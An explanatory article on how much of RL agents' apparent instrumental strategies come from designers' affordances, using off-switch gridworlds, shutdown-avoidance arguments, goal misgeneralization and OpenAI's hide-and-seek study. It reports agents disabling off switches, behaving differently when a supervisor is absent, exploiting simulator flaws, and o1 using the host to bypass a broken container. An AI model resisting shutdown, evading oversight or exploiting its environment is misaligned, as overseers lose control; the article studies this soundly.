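# Discovered Strategies and Designer-Supplied Affordances in Reinforcement Learning Environments

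## What do "instrumental strategy" and "affordance" mean in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The agent acts in an environment, such as a board game, a physics simulator or a computer with a command line. Some agents have done things that nobody rewarded directly, such as building shelters, clearing obstacles or blocking their own shutdown. Researchers often cite these cases as evidence that capable agents find useful intermediate steps for themselves. But the people who built the environments decided which objects the agent could move, which commands it could run and what it practised on, so judging how much the agent discovered requires knowing what they supplied. The term "instrumental strategy" refers to the useful intermediate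 steps an agent takes, and "affordance" refers to an action the environment makes possible.

### How an agent learns

At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, the state, and picks an action. The environment responds with a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its policy, nowadays usually a neural network that gives each available action a probability. Training tries to raise the total reward over time, the return, and later rewards usually count for less:

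G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps after the next one still counts for more than a third of its full value.

The agent learns by trying actions, partly at random, without being told which one was right. Training makes the actions that led to a high return more probable. Many methods also learn a value function, which estimates how much return will follow from a given state. This lets an action that brings no reward itself become more probable because it leads to a state from which rewards follow. An action the agent never tries can't become more probable this way, so what the agent learns depends heavily on what the environment makes easy to do.

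### Instrumental strategies

A robot that collects empty drink cans in an office has a battery that is either high or low. It can search for cans, which earns 2 points a step, or wait for people to bring them, which earns 1. When the battery is low, it can also recharge, which earns 0. Searching drains a high battery to low one time in five, and a low battery to flat half the time. If the battery goes flat, the robot loses 3 points, and then somebody rescues it and recharges it.

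When γ is 0.9, the best policy is to search while the battery is high and recharge when it is low, even though recharging earns no reward. When γ is below about 0.56, a robot with a low battery does better to wait for cans than to recharge.

An instrumental strategy, such as recharging in this example, is behaviour that earns no reward itself but that the agent pursues because it makes later reward more likely. If a chess program earns a point only for winning, capturing the opponent's queen is instrumental. Suppose the designers add a small bonus for every captured piece. This is a shaping reward, an extra reward for intermediate steps that speeds up learning. Capturing now earns reward directly, and the program may learn to capture pieces in games it goes on to lose. The two programs could play identically for many games, so nobody can tell whether a behaviour is instrumental without knowing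 the reward.

The word "because" in the definition has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, training made recharging more probable since higher returns followed it. This is true of the can-collecting robot even if its policy is a lookup table with two rows. On the strong reading, the agent itself represents the charger as a means to more cans. Showing this requires evidence from inside the agent.

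### Instrumental convergence

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation. Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, limits the thesis to sufficiently intelligent agents and bases it on the reasons they would have for pursuing these goals. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argues for self-protection using a chess machine, which has a reason to stay on because it cannot play good chess while it is off. The argument barely depends on the goal being chess. The LessWrong article *Instrumental convergence* imagines four machines that respectively maximise paperclips, maximise diamonds, keep a single button pressed and build a happy civilisation. If all four would find it useful to move matter and energy efficiently, then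 doing so is a convergent strategy.

These arguments rest on reasoning rather than observation, so cases in which a trained system seems to do what they predict attract a lot of attention. A much-quoted case comes from OpenAI's September 2024 safety report on o1, a language model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning (OpenAI, 2024). In a security exercise, o1 had to obtain a hidden string from a container, a packaged program that runs isolated from the rest of the machine. The container failed to start. The model tried and failed to repair it, then used the host machine's container-management software to launch a new copy with a start command that printed the string. OpenAI called this benign troubleshooting, but also said that it reflected key elements of instrumental convergence, because the model had gathered more resources once its goal proved impossible by the ordinary route.

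How much can one such case support? The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, separates two claims that talk of "incentives" tends to blur. One is that something would be useful to have. The other is that it is rational to pursue it. A billion dollars would help most people with most of their aims, yet few would be wise to spend their lives trying to get it, given the cost and the odds. Gallow then models an agent whose desires come at random from the space of all possible desires. Rationality alone does bias such an agent towards leaving less to chance, towards preserving its desires and towards keeping more choices open later. It does not bias the agent towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources, which make up most of Bostrom's list. (Theorems on power-seeking also average over many possible goals, in the form of reward functions.)

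Gallow can randomise the desires but has to stipulate the decision, because there is no natural way to spread probabilities over all possible decisions. An experiment is narrower still, since it has one environment and usually one reward, and the same people picked both. The thesis, in a later wording of Bostrom's that Gallow quotes, is about a wide range of goals and situations. A single case such as o1's is only one chosen combination of goal and situation.

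### Affordances

The word "affordance" comes from psychology. Gibson, in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of a 1979 book on vision, uses it for what the environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". An affordance is relative to the animal. A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting, but knee height differs between children and adults, and a hand that can grasp a five-inch cube cannot grasp a ten-inch one. An affordance does not depend on what the animal needs at the moment. A postbox offers anyone who writes letters in a place with a postal service a way to post them, even when they have nothing to post.

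Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, put this into the mathematics of reinforcement learning. They begin with an intent, the result that an action should have. For an action *a*, the intent Iₐ gives every state *s* a probability distribution over the states that ought to come next. The environment has its own distribution, P(·|s,a), over the states that do come next. The action achieves its intent in *s*, within a tolerance ε, if

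d(Iₐ(s), P(·|s,a)) ≤ ε

where d is the total variation distance: take the differences between the two distributions, ignore their signs, add them up and halve the sum. Identical distributions are at distance 0, and distributions with nothing in common at distance 1. An affordance is a set of state-action pairs that all pass this test.

Suppose a robot is meant to move one square to the left, but the floor is slippery and one time in five it stays where it is. The intent assigns all the probability to the left-hand square, while the environment assigns 0.8 to that square and 0.2 to the old one, so the distance is 0.2. Moving left is therefore an affordance in that state if the tolerance is 0.25, but not if it is 0.1. Against the left-hand wall the robot never moves, so the distance is 1, and moving left would be an affordance only with a tolerance of 1, which admits every action.

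This definition, like Gibson's, does not depend on reward. A coffee machine affords making coffee even if the agent should be going to sleep and the reward for drinking the coffee is negative. The definition does require a list of intents, and Khetarpal and colleagues acknowledge that having to write it in advance is a limitation. Anything the agent could bring about that is not on the list does not count as an affordance, however easy it is to do.

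*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) covers longer actions, such as picking up a block, and many tasks at once. When the robot's hand is next to the block, the action ends with the block in the gripper, so that pair of state and action achieves the intent. When the hand is across the room, the gripper closes on air and the intent fails. In the paper, an affordance is robust to a distribution of tasks if the intent has at most a small probability of failing in a task drawn from that distribution. Grasping an uncovered block is robust in this sense, but putting one block inside another is not, because it needs a hollow block of the right size and few tables have one. Whether an affordance is robust therefore depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the robot and the table.

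Some psychologists think that defining an affordance as only a possibility for action leaves too much out. *Affordances can invite behavior* (2012) draws on industrial design and architecture to argue that affordances can also invite an animal to act, and Withagen (2023), in *The Field of Invitations*, argues for distinguishing affordances from invitations. The distinction is also useful for artificial agents. A lever in a simulated room permits pulling. If the agent earns a point for touching the lever, or its instructions mention levers, the designer has partly chosen the strategy.

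### Where designers can supply a strategy

There are at least six places where this can happen.

- The action set: DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar used masks derived from human data to prune its possible actions, as Khetarpal and colleagues note.
- The objects: a stick within reach of a caged chimpanzee is a rake for pulling in a banana, in Gibson's example, much as the movable boxes in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment were building material.
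- The training tasks: a robot arm that meets a hollow block on every table will get far more practice at putting things inside it than one that rarely sees any.
- The reward: take away the 3-point cost of a flat battery and the can-collecting robot does best to stop recharging, since a rescue comes with a free charge.
- The prompt, for a language model: Zvi, in *AIs Will Increasingly Attempt Shenanigans*, describes tests from 2024 in which the prompt included the words "Nothing else matters", the testers let the model learn of its coming replacement, and the tools for copying itself elsewhere were at hand.
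- The pretraining text, again for a language model: Khetarpal and colleagues had a language model judge which arm movements were worth considering, with knowledge that came from text and not from practice at the table.

### How much did the design already contain?

Behaviours don't divide neatly into strategies that agents discovered and affordances that designers supplied, because every strategy uses some affordance. A robot can't recharge in an office without a charger, for example. An agent may also have to discover that a supplied affordance exists. In *Rediscovering Affordance*, Liao, Todi and colleagues (2022) built a virtual robot with an arm and eyes that learned how to operate buttons and knobs from success and failure alone. The robot discovered that it could turn a knob the researchers had supplied, so both descriptions are correct. It is therefore more useful to ask how much of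 the strategy the design already contained.

One rough gauge of how much the designers supplied is how often an untrained agent would produce the behaviour by chance. The can-collecting robot has three options when its battery is low, so if it picks at random it recharges a third of the time. If four compass moves replace "recharge" and the charger is twenty moves away, the robot has six options at every step, and a random agent would follow any particular twenty-move route about once in 3.7 quadrillion tries. An observer would describe both robots as going off to recharge, but in the three-option version the designers supplied nearly all of that behaviour as a single action.

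The gauge fails in two common situations. The first is when the designers add a point for each step towards the charger. This makes the long route easy to learn, so its low starting odds are weak evidence of what the agent had to find. The second is when the agent is a language model, which never starts from random choices because its pretraining and prompt have already made some commands far more likely than others.

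A designer-supplied affordance is one that somebody put into the environment on purpose, often with a use in mind, as when people build stairs so that a steep slope affords climbing. Gibson also thought that the natural environment may hold many affordances that no animal has yet used. An incidental affordance is a possibility that the designers left open without noticing, such as a flaw in a physics simulator that lets a body gain speed by colliding with a wall. In the formal terms above, it is a state-action pair with a reliable effect that nobody had put on the list of intents. Liao and colleagues review a slightly different idea, the "hidden affordances" of the design researcher William Gaver, which are possibilities that a user cannot perceive. One object can have both designer-supplied and incidental affordances. For example, a stone added to prop a door open can also serve as a hammer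 or a missile.

When an agent exploits an incidental affordance, nobody can have planted that route, but the rest of the strategy may still have come from the design. o1's container exercise involved both. According to ZME Science, OpenAI's report attributed the opening to a misconfigured container network, so the route through the host machine was incidental, as was the fault that blocked the ordinary route. The designers supplied the goal of reading the string and the means of running commands, and the pretraining text very probably included instructions for the container software. That left o1 to connect a failed container, a reachable control program and a start command that prints a file, which is real problem-solving, though much less than inventing the pursuit of resources.

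## What would each explanation predict if the environment or the reward changed?

An agent's surprising behaviour, seen once, can fit several explanations. These often make different predictions about a slightly different situation, so researchers can tell them apart by changing the environment or the reward and checking whether the agent still behaves the same way.

### The button

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal five steps away, and every step multiplies the value of that reward by 0.9. With probability q, an interruption strikes on the way and destroys the reward. The agent can rule this out by pressing a button, which costs one extra step. The two options are worth:

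- press: 0.9⁶ = 0.531
- walk straight to the goal: 0.9⁵ × (1 − q) = 0.590(1 − q)

Pressing the button is worthwhile only if q exceeds 0.1. At q = 0.5, walking straight is worth 0.295, a six-step detour to the button is worth more (0.314), and a seven-step detour is worth less (0.282).

The example resembles the off-switch environment from DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In that environment, the agent crosses a tile that has a 50% chance of stopping it permanently, unless it first detours to a button that disables the interruption.

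Suppose an agent trained at q = 0.5 presses the button in nearly every episode (one run from start to finish). To speed up training, its designers added a bonus for pressing, initially worth 0.06. The pressing has at least five possible explanations.

- Direct reward: the agent presses for the bonus. Even at q = 0, the bonus lifts pressing to 0.591, just above the 0.590 for walking straight.
- Easy discovery: the button was next to the starting square, or "press" was one of only a few actions, so an agent trying things at random was bound to hit on it.
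- Habit: pressing paid in training, and the agent now presses whenever it sees the button, whether or not it still pays.
- Means: the agent presses because of the interruption, and would stop if the risk disappeared or the walk became too long.
- Accident: this particular training run ended in pressing, and most others would not.

Some of these explanations can be true together. Easy discovery concerns how the agent found the button, while habit and means concern what it learned afterwards, so an agent can find a button by chance and then learn to use it as a means to an end.

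Accident is the easiest explanation to check, since doing so only takes more training runs. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) trained each algorithm 15 times in a version of the off-switch environment. With one algorithm, individual runs fluctuated between strategies, probably because training was unstable. A researcher who trained that algorithm only once, and happened to stop while it was disabling its off switch, could have reported this as a discovered strategy.

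### What each explanation predicts

Researchers can apply a change in two ways. In a retraining test, they train new agents under the changed conditions. In a frozen-policy test, they put an already trained agent into the changed conditions without letting it learn further. The table uses whichever test suits each change, and assumes that the frozen policy can observe both q and the value of the goal.

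| Explanation | q falls to zero (frozen policy) | Button moves away (new agents) | Bonus removed, q still 0.5 (new agents) | Goal loses its value (frozen policy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reward | Keeps pressing | Stop once the bonus no longer covers the walk | Stop pressing | Keeps pressing |
| Easy discovery | No clear prediction | Stop even where the detour would still pay | Keep pressing | No clear prediction |
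| Habit | Keeps pressing | Press as long as the detour pays | Keep pressing | Keeps pressing |
| Means | Stops | Press as long as the detour pays | Keep pressing | Stops |
| Accident | No clear prediction | Most never press, wherever the button is | Most never press | No clear prediction |

No column separates all five explanations. Setting q to zero separates habit from means, but an agent that presses for the bonus also carries on, just like one with a habit. Removing the bonus separates those two. Moving the button is the best test of easy discovery: without the bonus a six-step detour still pays, so if new agents give up on a button four steps away, they are failing to find it rather than rejecting it. (If the bonus stays in place, it pays for another step or two of walking.)

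The predictions in the bonus column have to be tested on newly trained agents, because reward affects a policy only through training. A frozen policy would keep pressing after the designers removed the bonus, even if it had learned to press only because of the bonus. At q = 0.5, pressing is worthwhile even without the bonus, so competent new agents should still learn to press. That would show that the bonus was unnecessary, but the first agent might still have been pressing because of it.

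In the last column, if the goal gives no reward and steps carry no penalty, pressing the button and not pressing it earn the same reward, so an agent that uses the button only as a means to the goal could do either. A small penalty per step removes the tie.

### Why retraining and freezing answer different questions

Suppose the designers remove the bonus, set q to zero and train ten new agents, and none of them presses. This result shows that the interruption was needed to produce the pressing, but not whether the first agent pressed out of habit or as a means to an end, because neither would develop without interruptions. Freezing the first agent's policy and setting q to zero could answer that question, but would not show which part of its training taught it to press.

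The result of a retraining test also depends on the learning algorithm. When Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms in the off-switch environment, A2C learned to use the button and Rainbow did not. Of the four algorithms that Langlois and Everitt compared, Q-learning and one variant of Sarsa left the off switch alone, while another variant of Sarsa and an evolution strategy, which keeps the policies that score best, disabled it.

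The split arises because the supervisor in that environment overrides the move the agent has chosen. Q-learning rates each situation by the best action available next, as if the agent were sure to carry it out, so it learns the best policy for a world without overrides. It does not learn to accept supervision in general. In another environment, where drinking whisky earns a small reward but makes later moves erratic, the two algorithms that had left the off switch alone also drank the whisky. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would take the drunkenness into account if the designers coded it as part of the world rather than as a change to the agent's actions. By the same reasoning, it would learn to press the button in the example above, where the interruption destroys the reward and overrides nothing. Whether an agent "discovers" the button can therefore depend on how the designers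 coded the interruption, which someone watching the agent would not notice.

Frozen-policy tests have a different weakness. If q drops from 0.5 to zero and nothing the agent observes changes, a frozen policy will press exactly as often as before. This would not be evidence of a habit, since a careful person would also keep pressing if nobody told them the danger was over. For the test to be informative, the agent needs a sign of the risk, such as a lamp that is red when interruptions are likely. The lamp must have varied during training, or the agent could not have learned what it signalled. An agent with a memory could instead estimate q from how often interruptions had occurred.

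Leike and colleagues built an environment in which the agent could observe whether a supervisor was present. The supervisor was there in half the episodes and punished the agent for taking a shortcut. Both algorithms they tested learned to take the shortcut only when the supervisor was absent. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) likewise let their agents observe how many steps remained before shutdown and how many more a button would add.

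### Habits that look like means

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an experiment in which agents collected apples and could pick up shields to protect themselves from monsters. A collision destroyed both the monster and the shield, so shields became useless once the monsters were gone. When tested on longer episodes, agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had encountered situations without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agents. All the agents would have seemed to use shields sensibly in short episodes, but only those that had experienced the absence of monsters during training learned to stop collecting them.

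An agent can similarly learn to collect keys for their own sake. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a maze in which the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened and used up a key each time. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, the agent still tried to collect as many keys as possible. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the same kind of maze and sorts levels by whether they can expose this behavior. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake behaves much like one that wants only chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the key-seeking agent makes long detours for keys it cannot use. Researchers could therefore learn almost nothing about which agent they had from a thousand successful runs on levels like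 the one with 3 keys and 10 chests.

An agent that uses an object correctly can still respond to it when it is useless. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a language-model agent always succeeded in fetching a key, unlocking a door and reaching its goal. Goal-like objects that were useless for the task still influenced its behaviour, perhaps because it had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games.

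Psychologists test animals for habits in much the same way. The review *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes two standard tests. In contingency degradation, the reward starts to arrive whether or not the animal acts. In devaluation, the animal eats its fill of the reward before the test, so it no longer wants more.

In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) trained 27 mice to press a lever for a flavoured drink. Some mice had two days on the final training schedule and others had seven. The researchers then let each mouse drink freely, either the flavour it had been earning or a different one, and counted its presses in a ten-minute session without rewards. The mice with less training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had been earning than after drinking the other one. The overtrained mice pressed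 about equally in both cases. The session is close to a frozen-policy test because the mice had no new rewards from which to relearn the value of pressing. The result is also a reason not to assume that more practice makes behaviour more purposeful, although a mouse's habits may not form for the same reasons as a neural network's.

### A counterfactual definition of intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that separates means from side effects. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided that action were also certain to cause the outcome. For example, someone who waters plants to make them grow would have no reason to water them if they were certain to grow anyway.

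In the button example at q = 0.5 with no bonus, pressing the button is worth 0.531 and walking straight to the goal is worth 0.295. If the interruption were off whatever the agent did, walking straight would be worth 0.590 and the agent would have no reason to press, so it intended to turn the interruption off. If the button also rang a bell, and the bell were going to ring anyway, walking straight would still be worth only 0.295. The agent would still press, so ringing the bell would be a side effect.

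A difference of 0.01 in the bonus can change what the agent counts as intending, even though it presses the button in both cases. With a bonus of 0.06, pressing is worth 0.591. Turning the interruption off in advance raises the value of walking straight to 0.590, just below that. Giving the agent the bonus in advance raises it only to 0.355, but doing both raises it to 0.650. In such cases Ward and colleagues look for the smallest set of outcomes that together remove the reason for the action, so here the agent intends both to turn off the interruption and to get the bonus. With a bonus of 0.05, pressing is worth 0.581, so turning the interruption off in advance is enough by itself, and the bonus is no longer part of the intention.

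These calculations depend on the agent's beliefs and values, which researchers usually can't look up. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural test, in which they fix the outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. They apply it to CoinRun, a video game, using one agent that was trained with the coin always at the far right of the level. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, the agent carried on to the far right, so getting the coin had not been its reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course. The first column of the table shows the same test for the button.

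Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every change and switches policy only when it gains by doing so. Real agents don't meet these conditions, and a change can also give the agent information that the researchers didn't intend to give. In one of their examples, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. GPT-4 more likely refused because the addition named the explosive and so alerted it to what it was translating, but the test, taken at face value, implies that it had intended to teach the user. Somebody who disconnects the interruption and paints the button grey to signal the change could draw a similarly mistaken conclusion, because the agent may not recognise a grey button.

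A two-line rule, "press if the lamp is red, otherwise walk", is also enough to pass the behavioural test. Meeting the definition doesn't show who supplied the strategy, because an agent can intend to turn off an interruption using a button that its designers placed beside it and rewarded it for touching.

### Does an agent resist shutdown only if it trained with shutdown?

Some sceptics of instrumental convergence think the training environment explains nearly all of this behaviour. They argue that a neural network does not contain the reward function that shaped it. If shutdown makes the agent lose reward in some training episodes, the agent will learn to resist it. An agent that never encounters shutdown in training has no chance to learn resistance and probably won't show any. Even an agent that did learn to resist may do so only in the exact situation it practised.

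In the button example, an agent trained at q = 0 and then frozen should therefore walk past the button at q = 0.5. This is very plausible for an agent trained in a single layout. Leike and colleagues trained agents to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, then moved the bridge by one square. The agents ran into the lava or bumped into the same wall for a whole episode. Agents that fail after such a small change are unlikely to work out what an unfamiliar button is for.

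*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) reaches the opposite conclusion mathematically. It assumes that the agent learns a reward function as its goal, and that every goal consistent with its behaviour in training is equally likely. The agent then faces a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on, and every state it can reach from there is one it never visited in training.

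If shutting down is best under some goal, the shutdown state must carry more reward than any state the agent could keep returning to. Swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and one of those repeatable states gives a goal under which the agent avoids shutdown, because it can collect the larger reward repeatedly by staying on, provided it does not discount the future too heavily. The swapped goal fits the training data equally well, because neither state occurred in training. With n repeatable states, each goal under which shutdown is best has n counterparts under which the agent avoids it, so at least n/(n+1) of the possible goals lead to avoiding shutdown, or at least 90% if n is 9.

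In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) rejects the assumption that all these goals are equally likely. Agents carry over what they learned in similar situations, so a model that has learned to leave other people's garden snakes alone will probably leave an albino snake alone too, even if it has never seen one. The proof also assumes that the agent acts optimally in the new situation, which requires knowing where each action leads. Sceptics doubt that the agent would know this, and the lava experiment gives them some support.

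But Thorstad's point about similar situations also counts against the sceptics. If agents generalise from similar experience, one that has learned to unlock gates and disarm traps might treat an interruption as another obstacle, even if it has never encountered a shutdown, though one that has learned to comply with requests might shut down when asked. Cullen and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that resistance stays tied to the exact situation an agent practised. They trained agents on 976 small grid worlds with buttons that delayed shutdown, using a reward that encouraged pressing them in some episodes but not others. In 200 worlds with new layouts, the agents still varied whether they pressed a button, and they collected about three quarters of the coin value available in the time they had chosen.

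All of those training worlds contained shutdown, so they cannot show what happens without it. Shutdown tests on language models cannot show this either, because pretraining text contains plenty about machines being switched off. A direct test would train one group of agents with no dangers, and another with many removable dangers and a lamp that signals the risk, but no shutdown. The researchers would then stop training both groups and put them in front of the button, with the lamp now signalling an interruption. If the second group pressed the button, the sceptical view would be wrong as stated, but the result would still fit a weaker version, in which agents resist shutdown only if their training contained something sufficiently like it.

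## What had the designers supplied in the hide-and-seek experiment?

In 2019 a team at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, awarding points only for hiding and finding. Over hundreds of millions of games, the agents began building forts, climbing ramps and riding on boxes. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) divides their behavior into six stages. The experiment became one of the best-known examples of agents discovering tools for themselves. Readers can examine it closely because the team described the rules, the rewards and some of what it had expected to see.

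### The rules of the game

One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a square arena with fixed walls and rooms, and boxes and ramps that the agents could move. A game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the simulator held the seekers still and gave no rewards, so the hiders could run away or rearrange the objects. In each of the other 144 steps, every hider received +1 if the whole team was out of the seekers' sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. The only other reward term was a penalty of 10 points for going too far outside the play area.

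Agents had three kinds of action, which they could combine in a single step:

- Move: push themselves across the floor or turn.
- Grab: attach themselves to the nearest object, if it was in front of them and within reach.
- Lock: fix an object in place, after which only their own team could unlock it.

The agents' neural networks began with random weights, so they encoded nothing about how to use a box or a ramp. The two teams learned through self-play, improving by playing each other. Baker and colleagues call the result an autocurriculum, in which each team's new strategy creates a new problem for the other, so nobody has to write a series of lessons.

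### The six stages

At first the agents moved at random. Then the hiders learned to run away and the seekers learned to chase them. After about 25 million games, the hiders were using their head start to build a fort by pushing boxes into doorways or against walls and locking them. The seekers took another 75 million games to learn to push a ramp against the fort, climb it and drop in over the wall. Ten million games later, the hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before they built anything.

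Baker and colleagues had expected this to be the last stage. But after about 380 million games in total, the seekers began to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the fort. The team called this box surfing. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before the seekers could move. Quanta Magazine's November 2019 article *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, based on interviews with the team, dates this final stage to 458 million games.

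| Stage | Games so far | Affordance it used | Designer-supplied or incidental? | Did the team expect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Early in training | Free movement, walls that block the view | Designer-supplied | Yes |
| Forts | 25 million | Movable boxes, the lock, the head start | Designer-supplied | Yes |
| Ramp use | 100 million | Movable ramps, walls low enough to cross from a ramp | Designer-supplied | Not surprised by it |
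| Ramp defence | 110 million | The lock, used on ramps | Designer-supplied | Not surprised, and thought it was the last stage |
| Box surfing | 380 million | Boxes and ramps, plus the ability to push while off the ground | Boxes and ramps designer-supplied, pushing off the ground incidental | No |
| Surf defence | 458 million | The lock, used on every box | Designer-supplied | No |

The entries on what the team expected come mostly from a Quanta Magazine article, and some are better supported than others. The team had predicted hiding, chasing and forts. The article does not list ramp use among the predictions, but it reports that none of the first four strategies surprised the researchers. This is weaker evidence than a prediction, because a strategy can seem obvious in retrospect. Still, a ramp has few uses in an arena full of walls except getting over them, so someone on the team probably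 had this use in mind.

The designers supplied everything that surf defence used, but did not expect the strategy. The hiders had been locking boxes since the second stage, but now they did it in response to a seeker strategy that nobody had foreseen. Knowing that the designers supplied an affordance therefore isn't enough to tell whether they also supplied the strategy.

### Why box surfing works

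A person standing on a crate cannot slide it across the floor by pulling on it, because their feet push it in the opposite direction with equal force. To move it, they would have to push against something else, such as the floor or a wall.

OpenAI's agents did not have this problem. The simulator moved an agent by applying a force directly to its body, whether or not the agent was touching the ground. When an agent on top of a box grabbed the box, the two were attached, so the force moved both of them:

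acceleration = (F − friction) / (mass of agent + mass of box)

The simulator applies a force to the agent, and the box slides if that force is larger than the friction underneath it. No such force acts on a person standing on a crate.

Surfing relied on a single incidental detail of how agents move, but it also depended on things the designers had supplied deliberately. The boxes were too tall to climb from the floor, so a seeker needed a ramp. Locking a ramp stopped it from moving but didn't make it harder to climb. The hiders' ramp defence kept ramps away from the fort, and it failed once a seeker could bring a box to the ramp.

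The researchers described this behaviour in two different ways. According to Quanta Magazine, they saw the unexpected strategies as proof that, in a setting with real-world rules, their system could discover tasks beyond what anybody expected. In the paper, Baker and colleagues list surfing among the "small inaccuracies" in the environment that agents are skilled at exploiting. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, also classifies hide-and-seek as exploiting environmental weaknesses. Baker and colleagues' description fits the physics better, because surfing depends on breaking a real-world rule. But the seekers still had to combine a box, a ramp and a quirk of the simulator without a person showing them how.

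### Other exploits, and a repaired arena

The agents also found incidental affordances other than surfing. Packt Hub, summarising OpenAI's video captions, mentions seekers that ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves into the air. Dharna and colleagues explain that hiders sometimes removed a ramp from the game by pushing it into a corner of the arena at an angle that forced it through the wall.

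Like ramp defence, this trick kept ramps from the seekers. Instead of using the lock that the designers had supplied, the hiders exploited a flaw in how the simulator handles collisions to push ramps through walls. Their use of both methods suggests that training favoured the outcome, a ramp that the seekers couldn't use, rather than one particular action. If they had only ever locked ramps, they could have simply learned a habit of locking things.

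The team added outer walls and the 10-point penalty in response to another exploit. In early versions the arena had no boundary, and hiders learned to pick up a movable wall and back away from the seekers indefinitely, using the wall as a shield. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders therefore always won, but according to the caption that Packt Hub summarises, this happened "in rare cases" when there was no penalty for leaving the play area.

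Before the six stages took place, the designers had already fixed the arena once to remove a winning strategy they didn't want. Hiders that could no longer run forever had more reason to build forts, although the designers did not tell them to build. The exploit is also evidence in the agents' favour, because carrying a wall as a shield is tool use that the designers had neither planned nor wanted.

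### Less visible help

Some of what the designers supplied is hard to notice in the videos of the games.

The rule about who can unlock an object is probably the most important. If seekers could unlock the hiders' boxes, a fort would protect the hiders only until a seeker reached and opened it. Ramp defence and surf defence would fail in the same way. Three of the six stages therefore rely on a rule that has no counterpart in most physical environments, where anybody can drag away a box somebody else has put down.

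The designers also made some of the boxes elongated, like sections of wall, so a single one could close a gap that might otherwise take several cubes. They gave the hiders 96 steps, or 40% of the game, to build without interference.

The designers gave the agents input that was already divided into objects. OpenAI's 2019 announcement describes this input as a representation of the separate objects and agents around them, with anything out of view masked out. An agent that learned from camera images would first have had to learn to distinguish a box from the floor and the walls. The designers also made grabbing a single yes-or-no choice that attached the agent to whatever was nearest.

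The parts of building a fort differ widely on the rough gauge from earlier, how often an untrained agent would do something by chance. An untrained agent chooses "lock" about half the time, so it will lock a box almost immediately if it happens to be facing one. Locking a box is therefore almost entirely the designers' contribution. Closing every entrance to a room within 96 steps, with the whole team inside, takes a much longer sequence of actions that random play would rarely produce.

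The designers also helped the agents through the training method. The agents could see only what was in front of them, but the value function, or critic, which affects an agent only during training, received the complete state of the game, including objects and players hidden from the agent. When Baker and colleagues restricted the critic to what the agent could see, the agents never got past the third stage, ramp use, with the same amount of computing.

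The critic could assign a higher value to a hider's situation when a ramp was locked in a distant corner, even if the hider couldn't see that corner. It contained no strategy and no rule that ramps should be locked. A critic with the agent's limited view would have to rely on memory or inference to locate the ramp. This is a plausible reason why agents did not learn ramp defence in particular without the full-view critic, although the comparison does not establish it.

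Scale also affected which strategies the agents discovered. OpenAI varied the batch size, the amount of experience used in each update of the networks. Agents trained with batches of 32,000 or more reached ramp defence, but those trained with batches of 8,000 or 16,000 did not reach it within the number of games allowed. A laboratory with the same arena and a smaller budget would have seen at most three stages, and might reasonably have concluded that the environment allowed no further strategies.

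### Was there no incentive to use tools?

The announcement emphasises that there were "no direct incentives for agents to interact with objects or to explore". This is true of the reward, which depended on who could see whom and on staying inside the play area. A hider that locked every box but stood in the open would lose a point at every step. Moving boxes and ramps was therefore instrumental, at least on the weak reading of the term.

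The timing also supports the researchers. Ramps were available from the beginning, but the seekers took about 100 million games to learn to use them strategically, and did so only after the hiders had started building forts. Boxes could also be surfed from the first game, but the seekers took about 380 million games to start doing it. The presence of useful objects alone would not easily explain these delays or their order. When OpenAI rewarded agents for novelty instead of hide-and-seek, they moved objects around with no apparent direction.

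The objection that lockable boxes and ramps were there to be used is also correct. Quanta Magazine describes the project's goal as observing how competition would drive the agents to find and use tools, and Dharna and colleagues write that the researchers had hoped for the fort-building and ramp-climbing. The announcement's claim depends on the word "direct". The designers did not reward tool use itself, but they rewarded hiding and prevented opponents from opening what an agent had locked, so building forts was a good way to win.

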